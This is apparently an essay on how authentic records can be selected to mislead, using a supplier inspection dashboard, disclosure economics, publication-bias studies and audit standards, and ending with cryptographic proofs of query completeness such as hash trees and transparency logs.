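An honest editor and a manipulator both select and order data. Suppose a buyer wants only high-pressure valves, and half of the 100 reports in an archive are unfavourable. Twenty of the reports cover high-pressure valves, and sixteen of those are unfavourable. An assistant gives the buyer ten reports, eight of them unfavourable, and puts one about a burst valve first. The assistant has preserved semantic integrity, because 80 per cent of the reports are unfavourable in both its selection and the relevant evidence. A comparison with the whole archive would wrongly suggest otherwise. An auditor therefore has to fix the question and the evidence population before judging any selection, and reasonable people may disagree about both.

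Slant can also arise by accident. The dashboard might list only reports with a typed rating, while the older and stricter inspectors write their ratings by hand. Their reports would never appear, and the buyer would be as badly misled as before.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, report that the most influential definition of manipulation is "hidden influence". On that view, a lawyer who deliberately slants the evidence in court isn't manipulating the judge, because the judge knows the lawyer's job and will hear the other side. Franklin and colleagues think covertness is a good sign of manipulation but not essential to it, since people can guilt-trip others openly.

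Whether the dashboard misleads seems to depend on whether the disclosure lets the reader correct for the slant. The buyer would know from the heading "Chosen by the supplier" that the reports were selected, but not whether the supplier had left out two bad reports or fifty. She could work that out from "Ten favourable reports, out of 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable".

The word "manipulation" usually suggests intent, and it would be unfair to apply it to the typed-ratings accident. But the buyer loses just as much from an accident, and an auditor can seldom see intent. MITRE (2025) suggests telling hostile from harmless uses of the same technique by context, such as who acted, with what privileges, and what else happened around the same time. For the selection rule, that context is an authorised employee making an approved change, with nothing odd before or after.

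It makes sense to define semantic manipulation separately from loss of semantic integrity. Manipulation requires a person who meant the display to mislead, or who learned that it did and left it alone because the result suited them. Loss of semantic integrity requires no such person, so an auditor can test for it without determining what anyone intended or knew. If the manager hears about the handwritten ratings and keeps quiet to get the contract renewed, the accident becomes manipulation, even though the display hasn't changed.

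### Outsiders, insiders, operators and software

An outsider without access to the dashboard can still influence what goes into it. Suppose the dashboard follows a fair rule and shows the ten most recent reports. The supplier pays independent inspectors for ten extra visits to its newest production line, and all ten go well. The buyer again sees ten good reports. The archive now holds 110 reports, of which 60 are favourable, so comparing the ten with the archive would still expose the slant.

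If the supplier pays for 300 such visits, 350 of the 400 reports are favourable, and even a random sample from the archive would look excellent. Every planted report is true, but the archive no longer represents the factory. A check on semantic integrity therefore has to cover how records are created as well as how the screen draws on them.

An insider, such as an employee who takes money from the supplier, can change the selection rule and get a colleague to approve the change. Cybenko and colleagues suggested modelling each insider's job and looking for behaviour that doesn't match it, but changing the rule does match the job of an employee who writes selection rules.

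The operator is the organisation that runs the system. When a search company or software vendor slants results for its own benefit, the slant is company policy, and the company usually chooses what an auditor will examine. Definitions that rely on authority fail when the operator is the one misleading people. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, for example, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) count a changed decision as legitimate if it results from an authorised source changing the facts, but the operator decides who is authorised.

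Software can also select data in a slanted way that nobody chose. A personalised dashboard might learn to show the reports that each buyer tends to open. If buyers prefer short reports, and inspectors write less when they find nothing wrong, favourable reports will rise to the top. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes incentive from intent, and notes that a recommender system can have an incentive to make its users more predictable, because that can increase engagement.

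To assign legal responsibility in such cases, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests either attributing to the software the intentions of its designers, its users or the product itself, or going by the harm that someone could have foreseen, as in negligence. Foreseeability is a reasonable basis for liability, but it also covers carelessness, which is a different fault from manipulation. The personalised dashboard lacks semantic integrity from the day it starts favouring short reports, but it has no manipulator until someone at the firm notices the pattern and decides to keep it.

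## Why selected evidence persuades even careful readers

Even if the buyer reads all ten reports and weighs them without error, they will still mislead her, because the right conclusion depends on how somebody chose the reports, and she doesn't know that.

### The buyer's calculation

Before the buyer opens the dashboard, she thinks there is an even chance that the supplier is sound. She knows from other suppliers that a sound one earns a favourable report 80 per cent of the time and an unsound one 50 per cent of the time, since even a badly run factory has good days.

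To update by Bayes' rule, she multiplies her starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the supplier is sound divided by its probability if the supplier is unsound. The ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, for a favourable report and 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, for an unfavourable one. If the inspections are independent of one another, she multiplies the ratios together.

Ten favourable reports multiply her odds by 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, taking them from 1:1 to 110:1, so she is now 99 per cent sure that the supplier is sound. Five favourable and five unfavourable reports would have multiplied her odds by 1.6⁵ × 0.4⁵, or about 0.11, and left her only 10 per cent sure. The whole archive, with fifty of each, would put the odds at roughly five billion to one against the supplier. Real inspections are never quite independent, so the five billion should not be taken literally, but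 the full archive is clearly evidence against the supplier.

The 99 per cent figure would be correct if the ten reports had been drawn at random. A random draw of ten from this archive would be all satisfactory about once in 1,700 tries. But the dashboard lists only satisfactory reports, so it can fill the screen whenever the archive holds at least ten of them. With 100 inspections, the archive will almost certainly hold that many whether the supplier is sound or unsound. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and a buyer who knows the rule should still put the probability that the supplier is sound at 50 per cent.

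That is much better than 99 per cent, but still far from what the archive supports. Knowing about the selection stops the buyer from drawing the wrong conclusion, but it can't give her the information in the other ninety reports.

Most buyers are somewhere between knowing the rule and never having thought about it. The table shows how sure a buyer should be after seeing ten favourable reports, depending on how strongly they already suspected that the reports were hand-picked. It assumes the ten are either hand-picked to be favourable or a random sample.

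| Probability she first gave to hand-picking | Belief that the supplier is sound |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% |

A buyer who allows a one-in-ten chance that the reports were hand-picked loses most of her confidence in the supplier, partly because ten favourable reports out of ten are themselves suspicious. Seeing them should raise her estimate of that chance to about two in three. A shrewder curator would include two unfavourable reports, which would make the set look more natural and still leave a buyer who took it for a random sample 87 per cent sure of the supplier.

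Selected evidence has its full effect only on readers who give almost no thought to how it was selected. Software users may often read this way, because no one is obviously trying to persuade them.

### When silence gives the curator away

A careful buyer should arguably do better than staying at 50 per cent. If a salesman has 100 test results and shows her ten, she can ask herself why he kept back the other 90.

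Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, turned this idea into a model, and another economist, Sanford Grossman, published a similar one the same year. Milgrom's salesman knows some facts about his product and earns commission on his sales. He may conceal any of the facts but cannot misreport them. His statements can be vague, such as "at least ten inspections were favourable", as long as they are true. The buyer protects herself by assuming that anything he withholds is very unfavourable. If he showed her ten good reports out of 100, she would treat the other ninety as bad. The salesman therefore does best by showing her everything, because she will assume that whatever he hides is worse than it is.

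Hidden evidence comes out in stages. Imagine ten suppliers whose shares of favourable reports are 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on up to 100 per cent. Each can publish its share or say nothing. If all ten say nothing, a buyer has to assume the average, 55 per cent, so the suppliers at 60 and above gain by publishing. The buyer now knows that the silent suppliers have shares between 10 and 50, with an average of 30, so the suppliers at 40 and 50 publish too. The average of the rest falls to 20, so the supplier at 30 publishes. It then falls to 15, and the supplier at 20 publishes. Only the worst supplier is left, and the buyer can work out its share from its silence.

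Milgrom's result requires that communication cost nothing, that misreporting be banned, and that the buyer be able to detect any withholding. Security controls enforce the ban well, but they do nothing to help the buyer detect withholding.

The buyer with the dashboard doesn't know how many reports exist. Even if she knew there were 100, she couldn't infer much from seeing only ten, because the author may have shortened the list just to make it readable. The list would look the same whether ten of the reports were good or ninety-five were.

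Suppose there are 100 reports on a supplier and the screen shows fifty, all favourable. If the buyer is sure that the author would have shown every favourable report he had, the other fifty must be unfavourable, and the supplier is almost certainly unsound. If the screen has room for just fifty lines, she learns only that at least fifty reports are favourable, and her belief that the supplier is sound should rise to about 65 per cent. She cannot tell which conclusion is right unless she knows the software's display limit.

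The buyer also has to know who is presenting the evidence and what they stand to gain. In Milgrom's model, everyone knows that the salesman is on commission. But the dashboard comes from the buyer's employer, so she may reasonably assume that whoever wrote it had no stake in the contract.

Later economists relaxed the assumptions. Robert Verrecchia, in 1983, made disclosure costly, and Ronald Dye, in 1985, let the audience be unsure whether the seller had any information to disclose. In both models the seller can reveal good news and withhold bad news, even when the audience is perfectly rational. Dye's model is close to the dashboard case because a user who can't see the evidence population usually doesn't know whether there is anything more to see, so she has no particular reason to read an omission as bad news.

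### Persuasion with nothing hidden

A law requiring full disclosure may not solve the problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender who must report everything he finds can still gain if he controls what he looks for.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions whether or not the defendants are guilty. He and the judge both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to be right, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, and he must then report the full outcome honestly.

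If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, and if he investigates perfectly, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. Given a result that points to guilt, the chance of guilt is exactly half, so the judge convicts, and the conviction rate is 60 per cent. He can't raise the rate further, because with 31 innocent people in the group the chance of guilt would fall below half and she would acquit everyone in it.

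The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, and she reasons correctly, but the investigation doesn't make her verdicts any more accurate. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right about 70 defendants in 100. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent people, so she is still right about 70.

The method works because the judge can only convict or acquit. Evidence that makes her a bit surer of innocence does not hurt the prosecutor, since she was going to acquit anyway. He can therefore choose an investigation that clears some defendants completely, which makes the remaining results just strong enough for her to convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that, in general, a sender gains if the other person would not already do what he wants and small changes in her beliefs would not change her action.

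Renewing a contract is also all or nothing. Suppose the buyer is 50 per cent sure that the supplier is sound and will renew only if she becomes at least 80 per cent sure. A sender who wanted her to renew and could design the inspections would pass every sound supplier and a quarter of the unsound ones. A pass would then make her exactly 80 per cent sure, and she would renew 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under perfect inspections and never without inspections. The supplier who pays for extra visits to its newest production line is attempting something similar.

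In the model, though, the buyer has some protection as long as she knows the design, because under Bayes' rule her beliefs must average out to the prior. In the prosecutor's case, a 60 per cent chance of being half sure of guilt and a 40 per cent chance of being certain of innocence average out to the original 30 per cent chance of guilt. The buyer may make choices that suit the sender, but she isn't overconfident. For example, when the judge is half sure of guilt, half of those defendants are guilty.

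A buyer who mistakes the dashboard's ten reports for a random sample loses that protection. She would be 99 per cent sure that each supplier the rule displayed was sound, when only half of them were. Her employer could discover the error by counting how many of the suppliers she trusted let the firm down, but only after signing many contracts.

### Paltering in a negotiation

These models describe readers who think about the sender's motives. Experiments suggest that people often don't, even with the sender sitting opposite them.

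Rogers and colleagues had 80 students each play the owner of a piece of land and negotiate its sale in person with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth $36 million to $44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development, and students earned a bigger bonus for a higher price. The buyer planned commercial development, and the instructions prompted the sellers to ask him whether he did.

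Some buyers admitted that their plan was commercial, and others lied about it. The rest paltered, which means they misled sellers with true statements such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." Among sellers who heard the truth, 92 per cent understood that the plan was commercial, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard the palter and 3 per cent of those who heard the lie. The lowest price the sellers would accept averaged $53.64 million after the truth, $46.46 million after the palter and $45.23 million after the lie. The difference between the last two averages was not statistically significant.

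Milgrom's sceptical buyer would have taken alarm at a reply that avoided a direct question. These sellers had asked the right question and could see that the person answering had opposite interests, so they were better placed than the dashboard's buyer. They still trusted the buyers who paltered about as much as the honest ones, until the researchers revealed the plan.

The experiment is small, and the sellers had a reason to believe the palter because they already knew that the buyer's firm built homes. Francesca Gino, a co-author of the experiment, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which Gino denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, where Gino's collaborators account for their joint work, three of the other four co-authors say that Gino took no part in collecting the data for this experiment, and the fourth doesn't know.

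In another of the team's experiments, online participants imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start, with a chance of a one-dollar bonus if the sale went through. One group could choose between the truth and a flat lie, and 55 per cent lied. Another group could choose between the truth and a true but misleading remark about how well the car had started in the cold, and 71 per cent chose the remark, although it gave them a lower chance of the bonus than the lie gave the first group. People rated the misleading remark as more ethical than the lie. If that carries over to the workplace, some employees who would never forge an inspection report might be willing to choose which ones the buyer sees.

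### True stories about vaccines

In a 2024 *Science* paper, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand compared misleading true stories with falsehoods on a much larger scale. According to *Study*, CIDRAP's news report on the paper, they measured how the headlines of 130 vaccine stories changed thousands of survey participants' intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They then used those results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that Facebook's roughly 233 million American users could see in the first three months of 2021.

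Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more persuasive when people saw them, but they drew 8.7 million views, or 0.3 per cent of the total. Unflagged stories that still implied the vaccine was harmful drew hundreds of millions of views. The team estimated that the unflagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 percentage points per user and the flagged ones by 0.05, a 46-fold difference.

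One *Chicago Tribune* article, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, got more than six times as many views as all the flagged links combined. The headline was true, and it said that officials were investigating the cause. To judge the risk, readers also needed to know how many vaccinated people had not died, and how many people of the doctor's age die in any two weeks without a vaccine. Newspapers don't run stories about doctors who are still healthy two weeks after a vaccination. This selection could mislead readers even if nobody at the paper wanted to discourage them from getting vaccinated.

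The 46-fold figure is a prediction from stated intentions, not from observed vaccinations, and an unflagged story was not necessarily accurate. The result comes from exposure, since MIT Sloan (2024), where Allen and Rand worked, says the unflagged content was less persuasive but far more widely seen. This is worrying for an audit because a check for falsehood removed the more persuasive material and let through the material that did more harm in total.

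### Antidepressant trials

In both of those studies, the researchers decided what counted as misleading. Medicine offers a cleaner test, because for some drugs a regulator holds the complete set of trials and anyone can compare it with what the journals published.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) examined trials of twelve antidepressants. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to rely on, and say in advance how it will analyse the results. The FDA's file on the twelve drugs held 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The agency judged 38 positive and 36 negative or questionable.

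Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the other 36, they published three as not positive and eleven in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, made them look positive. The remaining 22 were not published. A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94 per cent. The FDA counted 38 out of 74, or 51 per cent.

The drugs also looked stronger than they were. An effect size here is the difference between the average results on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the spread of patients' results. Turner and colleagues found an effect size of 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's file. The FDA's figure for the published trials alone was 0.37, so about 60 per cent of the inflation came from leaving trials out. The rest came from how the articles reported the trials that were published. Nine articles omitted the result that the company had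 originally named as the main one.

Reading more carefully would not have helped someone who had only the journals. A statistician who pooled all the published results would have calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.45 for the true effect, which excludes the FDA's 0.31. Many statistical tests for selective reporting exist, but according to Turner and colleagues none can reliably detect it or rule it out. The FDA did not depend on such tests, because it knew which trials existed. It was like Milgrom's buyer who can detect withholding, while the doctors were like the buyer with the dashboard.

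Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had not submitted the disappointing trials, the journals had turned them down, or both.

Rules introduced in 2005 and 2007 required companies to register clinical trials and report their results. A follow-up study, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had openly reported 47 per cent of the negative trials, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs, and the inflation of apparent efficacy had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. Disclosure theory predicts roughly this result when withholding becomes easier to detect. But the newer trials were also about three times as large, and the study covered only four drugs.

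Journals published two trials of vilazodone, one of the four drugs, and both were positive. The FDA's file contained seven trials, and the five unpublished ones were all negative. Turner and colleagues list no public registry number for any of those five, so a doctor who searched the registries would have had little reason to suspect they existed.

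## The argument that integrity audits cannot detect selection

A doctor who checked every published antidepressant trial for forgery would have found nothing wrong and would still have known nothing about the unpublished ones. The auditor of the supplier dashboard can open the archive, but she uses it only to confirm that the ten reports on the screen are genuine. The argument that she cannot detect the slant runs as follows:

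1. An integrity audit judges records by where they came from, whether anyone has changed them since, and whether the people who handled them had authority to do so.
2. Someone with authority over a display can choose which authentic records it shows without affecting any of those things.
3. The audit evidence is therefore the same whether that person chose fairly or slanted the choice.
4. A test applied to the same evidence gives the same verdict.

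An integrity audit that passes a fair display will therefore pass a slanted one too. Most of the objections concern what an integrity audit examines and how much an authorised person can do without leaving a trace, but one part of the argument rests on logic alone.

### A proof about subsets

Many integrity checks work item by item. The auditor verifies the signature and hash of each report, and if every report passes, she approves the collection.

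Suppose a test applies a pass-or-fail check to each report in a set and accepts the set whenever every report passes. If all 100 reports in the archive pass, the test accepts every subset of them, whatever the check is.

Let *S* be any subset of *A*. Every report in *S* is also in *A*, so it passes *p*. *T* accepts any set whose members all pass *p*, so *T* accepts *S*.

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten reports from 100, and *T* accepts them all. About ten billion of those selections contain only favourable reports, and another ten billion only unfavourable ones. Better signatures would not help, because the proof holds whatever *p* is. *T* even accepts a blank screen. Clark and Wilson accepted the same consequence for an empty computer system when replying to comments on their model in Katzke and Ruthberg, because "if there is no data there can be no corrupted data".

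The same problem arises in the study of program behaviour. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) starts from rules such as "never write to the network after reading a file". A system obeys such a rule if each of its runs does, so removing runs cannot make it disobey. Other policies apply to all the runs together, such as a limit of one second on the average response time. If 95 runs out of 100 take half a second each and five take six seconds, the average is 0.775 seconds, which is within the limit. The five slow runs alone average six seconds, so removing the other 95 would break the policy.

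Clarkson and Schneider call a policy on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. The Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* explains that narrowing a secure system can make it insecure, because a subset of its runs may violate a policy that the full set satisfies. For example, a program might output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no way to predict which. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. A narrower version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the original could have done, but it reveals the secret.

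Whether a selection is fair also depends on the whole set of reports shown, since leaving out one bad report may be harmless if the screen shows four others. But a test of the whole set can still miss omissions. An auditor might check that no two reports contradict each other. If no two of the 100 reports do, then no two of the ten on the screen do either, and the slanted screen passes again. She needs a test that can reject the ten while accepting the 100, and she has to examine records that are not on the screen to know what the ten should look like.

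The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American listed companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, warns that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and tells her to sample from a source that includes them. To look for sales missing from a ledger, for instance, she can start from the shipping documents and check that each shipment has an entry.

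For the dashboard, that means starting from the archive. But while every sale belongs in the ledger, a ten-line screen has to omit ninety reports, so the auditor still needs a standard for which ones to omit. Under AS 2315, she should choose her own samples so that they can be expected to represent the population, with every item having a chance of selection. The dashboard gives the unfavourable reports no chance of selection, but the standard does not apply to the dashboard's author.

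### Whether integrity already covers omission

Leaving a record off a screen does not destroy it, though one objection is that it does. Several entries in NIST's glossary mention deletion as well as alteration, and the ninety omitted reports are as invisible to the buyer as deleted ones would be. But if omission destroyed records, a buyer who asked for last month's reports would be destroying all the earlier ones.

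The word "complete" is harder to dismiss. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) describes processing integrity as systems performing their intended functions free from error, delay, "omission, and unauthorized or inadvertent manipulation". But the dashboard omits nothing its specification requires.

Read literally, the words about manipulation leave out manipulation that is both deliberate and authorised. If the dashboard drops handwritten reports by accident, an auditor could call that inadvertent manipulation and report it. If a manager then finds out and formally approves the rule that drops them, the auditor can no longer do so, although the buyer sees exactly the same screen.

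Tests of external consistency, the agreement between records and the world, can also miss selection. Auditors test a company's receivables, the debts that customers owe it, by asking the customers to confirm them. If the dashboard's auditor asked the inspectors to confirm the ten reports, they would confirm all of them. PCAOB cautions that confirming recorded receivables will not reveal unrecorded ones, and the same is true of inspection reports. If she visited the factory, she would probably learn that the screen gives a false impression, but she would then be inspecting the supplier rather than auditing the dashboard.

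Accountants' wider definitions of integrity weaken the argument more. *Information Integrity* (Trites, 2013), a white paper for the American and Canadian accounting institutes, defines integrity as how faithfully information represents its subject and how fit it is for its intended use. Trites warns that leaving out an attribute can make information misleading, and that people who move information into a new context may lose the explanation readers need. The paper also distinguishes a report on the controls over a system from a report on the information itself. An accountant hired to report on the screen as a record of the supplier's inspections could fail the screen.

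AICPA later issued criteria along these lines. According to EY's summary, *AICPA issues criteria for describing a set of data* (2020), a set of data should come with a description of its purpose, its sources, the population of events it includes, and the factors used to include or exclude items. In one of EY's examples, a company wants to sell benchmark statistics to tyre retailers, who will not pay for them unless they trust the data. The dashboard would fail these criteria, because nothing on the screen tells the buyer that the software picked only satisfactory reports. So an audit that is called a data integrity audit could catch this problem.

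It would be easy to satisfy, however. AICPA's *Criteria for describing a set of data and evaluating its integrity* (2024) evaluates data "relative to its description". A manager could keep the same ten reports, add an honest note about the rule, and pass. The buyer would know not to treat the ten as a random sample, but still wouldn't know what the other ninety contain. The organisation also decides whether to commission a report under these criteria.

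SOC 2's points of focus for processing integrity contain nearly the same list, including the population and the reasons for exclusion. These points are suggestions that accompany the criteria, and AICPA does not require anyone to assess whether an organisation has addressed each one. The claim that an integrity audit looks only at source, change and authority therefore holds for audits that use the usual security definition, but not for some that accountants could perform.

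### Approved and unapproved changes

Change control should catch a slanted rule that nobody approved, since the SOC 2 criteria cover both approving changes and monitoring for unapproved ones.

If a manager approved the rule, the auditor needs a criterion to object to it. SOC 2 may provide one, since it requires organisations to manage changes in a way that meets their objectives, and AICPA relates those objectives to management's commitments to customers in contracts and public statements. The auditor can report the slanted rule if it breaks a software vendor's promise of "a representative selection of inspection reports", but probably can't if the vendor promised "convenient access to inspection reports".

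A manipulator can also get a change approved by misdescribing it. They might write "shorten list to ten" in the request when the code also filters out bad reports. An auditor who compares the request with the code will find the mismatch. A more careful manipulator would write "filter by status", which is true and unlikely to draw attention.

Blocking data before they arrive is usually an ordinary breach. If an intruder cuts off uploads from the three strictest inspectors, every report that arrives is authentic, but the intruder has interfered without permission and the logs show that uploads from all three stopped on the same day. A security team should treat that as a failure of integrity or availability. If a manager instead ends the three inspectors' contracts because they are strict, the uploads also stop, but the logs show that IT closed the accounts promptly, which the auditor will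 count in the organisation's favour.

### Whether the evidence is really the same

A fair dashboard and a slanted one list different reports, and their programs contain different rules. But the auditor's questions have the same answers for both: whether the signatures are valid, whether the hashes match, whether someone approved the rule, and whether the output follows it. The argument is therefore that the verdict is the same for both, since it depends only on those answers, even though the evidence differs.

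The working group on auditing at the 1987 workshop would have let the auditor question the rule itself. In its view, reported in Katzke and Ruthberg, an audit compares a system's behaviour with expectations "after considering whether those expectations are appropriate". But the group gave no measure of an appropriate expectation, so she would have to rely on her own idea of a fair list, and another auditor might have a different one.

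Human auditors don't always reach the same verdict on the same evidence. Suppose they fail one dashboard in twenty. If the answers to their questions are the same for fair and slanted dashboards, they will fail one in twenty of each, so neither a pass nor a fail is evidence of whether a dashboard is slanted. A buyer who thought there was a 30 per cent chance that a dashboard was slanted should still think so after reading a clean opinion.

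### Should security judge meaning?

Some security specialists would accept this argument and say that audits are right to check only integrity. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, develops specifications for attaching a verifiable history to digital content. Its guiding principles rule out value judgements about whether that history is "good" or "bad", and limit the specifications to checking whether the history belongs to the content, is correctly formed and is free from tampering.

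There are good reasons for such restraint. Two people who verify a signature will get the same answer, but they may disagree about whether ten reports give a fair picture of a factory, and a security auditor may know nothing about valves. A security department that could block a briefing because its readers might draw the wrong conclusion could also abuse that power to slant its colleagues' decisions. Critics of auditing selection also doubt that a neutral ranking exists to compare a display with, a dispute that is sharpest over web search.

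These are reasons to give the job to someone other than the security staff, but they don't show that anyone is doing it. The buyer may assume that a clean integrity audit covers what she sees on her screen. Even an auditor who knows nothing about valves could correct that assumption by adding one sentence to her opinion, saying that she did not examine how the dashboard chooses reports.

The line between checking data and judging meaning is also less sharp than the objection suggests. Noninterference, a security policy that is one of Clarkson and Schneider's main examples, requires that commands from users with high clearances have no effect on what users with low clearances observe. Security specialists consider this part of their field, although it concerns what a person could learn from a display.

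An auditor could apply this idea by swapping the favourable and unfavourable ratings in a test copy of the archive and running the selection rule again. A rule that lists the ten most recent reports will pick the same ten, while the rule that lists satisfactory ones will pick a different ten. A manipulator could evade the test by choosing reports from the most lenient inspectors, and some honest rules, such as "show the worst reports first", would fail it. Still, the test would have exposed this dashboard without anyone having to decide what the buyer should believe.

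### Where the argument holds

The argument applies when the records are genuine, nobody has broken a rule in collecting or choosing them, and no specification, contract or audit criterion defines a fair selection. Whether those conditions hold depends a good deal on who is responsible for the slant.

| Source of the slant | What the auditor finds | Would an ordinary integrity audit catch it? |
|---|---|---|
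| An intruder blocks some inspectors' uploads | Unexplained gaps in the input | Probably |
| An employee changes the rule without approval | A change with no approval | Yes, if the logs are intact |
| An employee gets approval by misdescribing the change | Code that does not match the request | Only if she compares the two |
| A vendor slants the list after promising a representative one | A broken commitment | Yes, if the audit covers that promise |
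| A manager approves a slanted rule | An approved rule that works as specified | No |
| A supplier pays for extra visits to its best production line | Genuine reports from authorised inspectors | No |
| Software learns to favour short reports | Approved software that works as designed | Probably not |

The argument is strongest for software that must leave out most of the data it holds, because the curator then has the most room to select. If a system holds fifty favourable and fifty unfavourable reports, a screen that shows eighty of them must include at least thirty unfavourable ones, but a screen that shows fifty or fewer need not include any. The argument is weaker for systems that are specified to show everything. A payroll run, for example, should include every employee, so an auditor can find a missing name by comparing two lists.

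## Proving that nothing was left out

The payroll auditor's second list lets her test for completeness, meaning that a set contains every record that meets a stated condition. Completeness is a claim about the whole set, so she can't establish it by examining only the records she was given.

Companies that keep their databases on someone else's computers face this problem with every query result. *Integrity Authentication for SQL Query Evaluation on Outsourced Databases* (Zhang, Dong and Wang, 2018) distinguishes four properties a customer would want to check. Suppose a manager asks for everyone who earns less than $10,000, and the correct result is three people earning $2,000, $3,500 and $8,010. If the result swaps the names on two records, it isn't authentic. If it includes someone earning $12,100, who doesn't meet the condition, it isn't sound. If it omits the person earning $3,500, it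 isn't complete. If it comes from last month's table, it isn't fresh.

Zhang and colleagues measure completeness by recall. If D is the database, Q(D) the right answer to the question Q, and R the answer that came back, then

recall = |R ∩ Q(D)| / |Q(D)|

and the answer is complete if recall is 1. With the person on $3,500 missing, recall is two thirds, although both remaining records are genuine. The manager can't work this out from R alone, because she doesn't know how many people belong in Q(D).

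### Vouching and tracing

Accountants deal with omissions by paying attention to the direction of a test. Vouching starts from a ledger entry and goes back to the supporting document, such as an invoice, to check that the transaction happened. Tracing starts from the document and looks for the ledger entry, to check that the transaction was recorded. Acadifi's *When should I trace instead of vouch*, a guide for exam candidates, advises tracing whenever the risk is that something is missing.

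The auditor of the supplier dashboard was vouching when she matched the ten reports on the screen with the originals in the archive. To trace, she could take the inspectors' invoices and look for a report on each visit billed. That would expose an inspection whose report never reached the archive.

Iskander (2012), a student, asked on an accountancy forum whether tests of controls have a direction too. The tutor Ken Garrett replied that they don't really, because a control either takes place or it doesn't. Security audits consist mostly of tests of controls, which may be partly why security auditors seldom think about direction.

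Only someone who can see both lists can do the tracing. The buyer sees only her screen, and the archive's owner may have good reasons not to give her access. Cryptographers have found a way to give her a short fingerprint of the whole archive instead.

### Hash trees

Pang, Jain and colleagues (2005), in *Verifying Completeness of Relational Query Results in Data Publishing*, consider an owner who gives a database to a publisher, which answers users' questions. The users trust the owner but not the publisher. Pang and colleagues describe an earlier method by Devanbu and others.

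Suppose the database has four records, with the keys 3, 7, 9 and 14. The owner sorts the records by key and hashes each one, giving a, b, c and d. The owner then hashes these in pairs, giving e = h(a | b) and f = h(c | d), where h is the hash function and | joins two values end to end. Finally, the owner computes the root, h(e | f), and signs it. The root is one short value, but changing any record would change it.

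A user asks for all records from 5 to 10. The publisher returns 7 and 9, together with 3 and 14, the records on either side of the range. The user checks that 3 is below the range and 14 is above it. She hashes the four records in the order given, combines the hashes into a root and compares it with the root the owner signed. If the roots match, the four records are consecutive in the owner's sorted list, so no other record lies between 5 and 10.

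If the publisher wanted to hide record 9, it could send 3, 7 and 14 and claim that 14 comes right after 7. But the user needs a record or a hash in third place to rebuild the root. If the publisher puts 14 there, the root comes out wrong. If it sends the hash of 9 without the record, the root comes out right, but the user can see that a record is missing between 7 and 14. A test that checks records one at a time would accept any subset of a genuine archive, including 7 on its own.

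An empty answer needs a proof too. If the user asks for records from 10 to 13 and there are none, the publisher has to show that 9 and 14 are neighbours. The owner can add dummy records to mark the ends of the list, where a record has only one neighbour.

In this example the user ends up with the whole database, but a larger database wouldn't require that. With a million records the tree has about twenty levels, and the user would need fewer than forty extra hashes to check a short range, because the publisher can send the hash of a whole branch in place of its records. However, the owner needs a separate tree for each way of sorting the records, and the neighbouring records may be confidential. In Pang's example, a junior personnel officer may see only salaries below $9,000, but the neighbouring record would reveal a salary of $12,100. Pang and colleagues therefore designed a way to prove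 that the next record lies outside the range without disclosing its value.

The publisher could also answer from last month's tree, which still has a valid signature, and omit everything the owner has added since. The owner can deal with this by dating each signature, as long as users reject old ones.

All of this protects the user from the publisher but not from the owner. An owner who removes 9 before building the tree can sign a root over 3, 7 and 14, and every proof will succeed.

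### Transparency logs

A transparency log makes it harder for the owner of a set of records to change them later or deny having held them. The best-known logs hold web certificates, the signed documents browsers use to recognise genuine sites. Certificate authorities have sometimes issued these to the wrong people. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs, which anyone can search for certificates that shouldn't exist.

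The log is a hash tree that only grows. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines two proofs that the log must be able to supply. An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log, and for a log of seven entries it takes at most three hashes. A consistency proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. For example, if the log has grown from four entries to seven, the reader combines the old root with one hash covering the three new entries, and the result should be the new root.

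A dishonest operator can pass both tests by keeping two versions of a log. If the inspection archive were a log, its operator could show the auditor all 100 reports and the buyer a version holding only the 50 favourable ones. Each version would grow properly, and each reader's proofs would succeed. The auditor and the buyer would find out only by comparing roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

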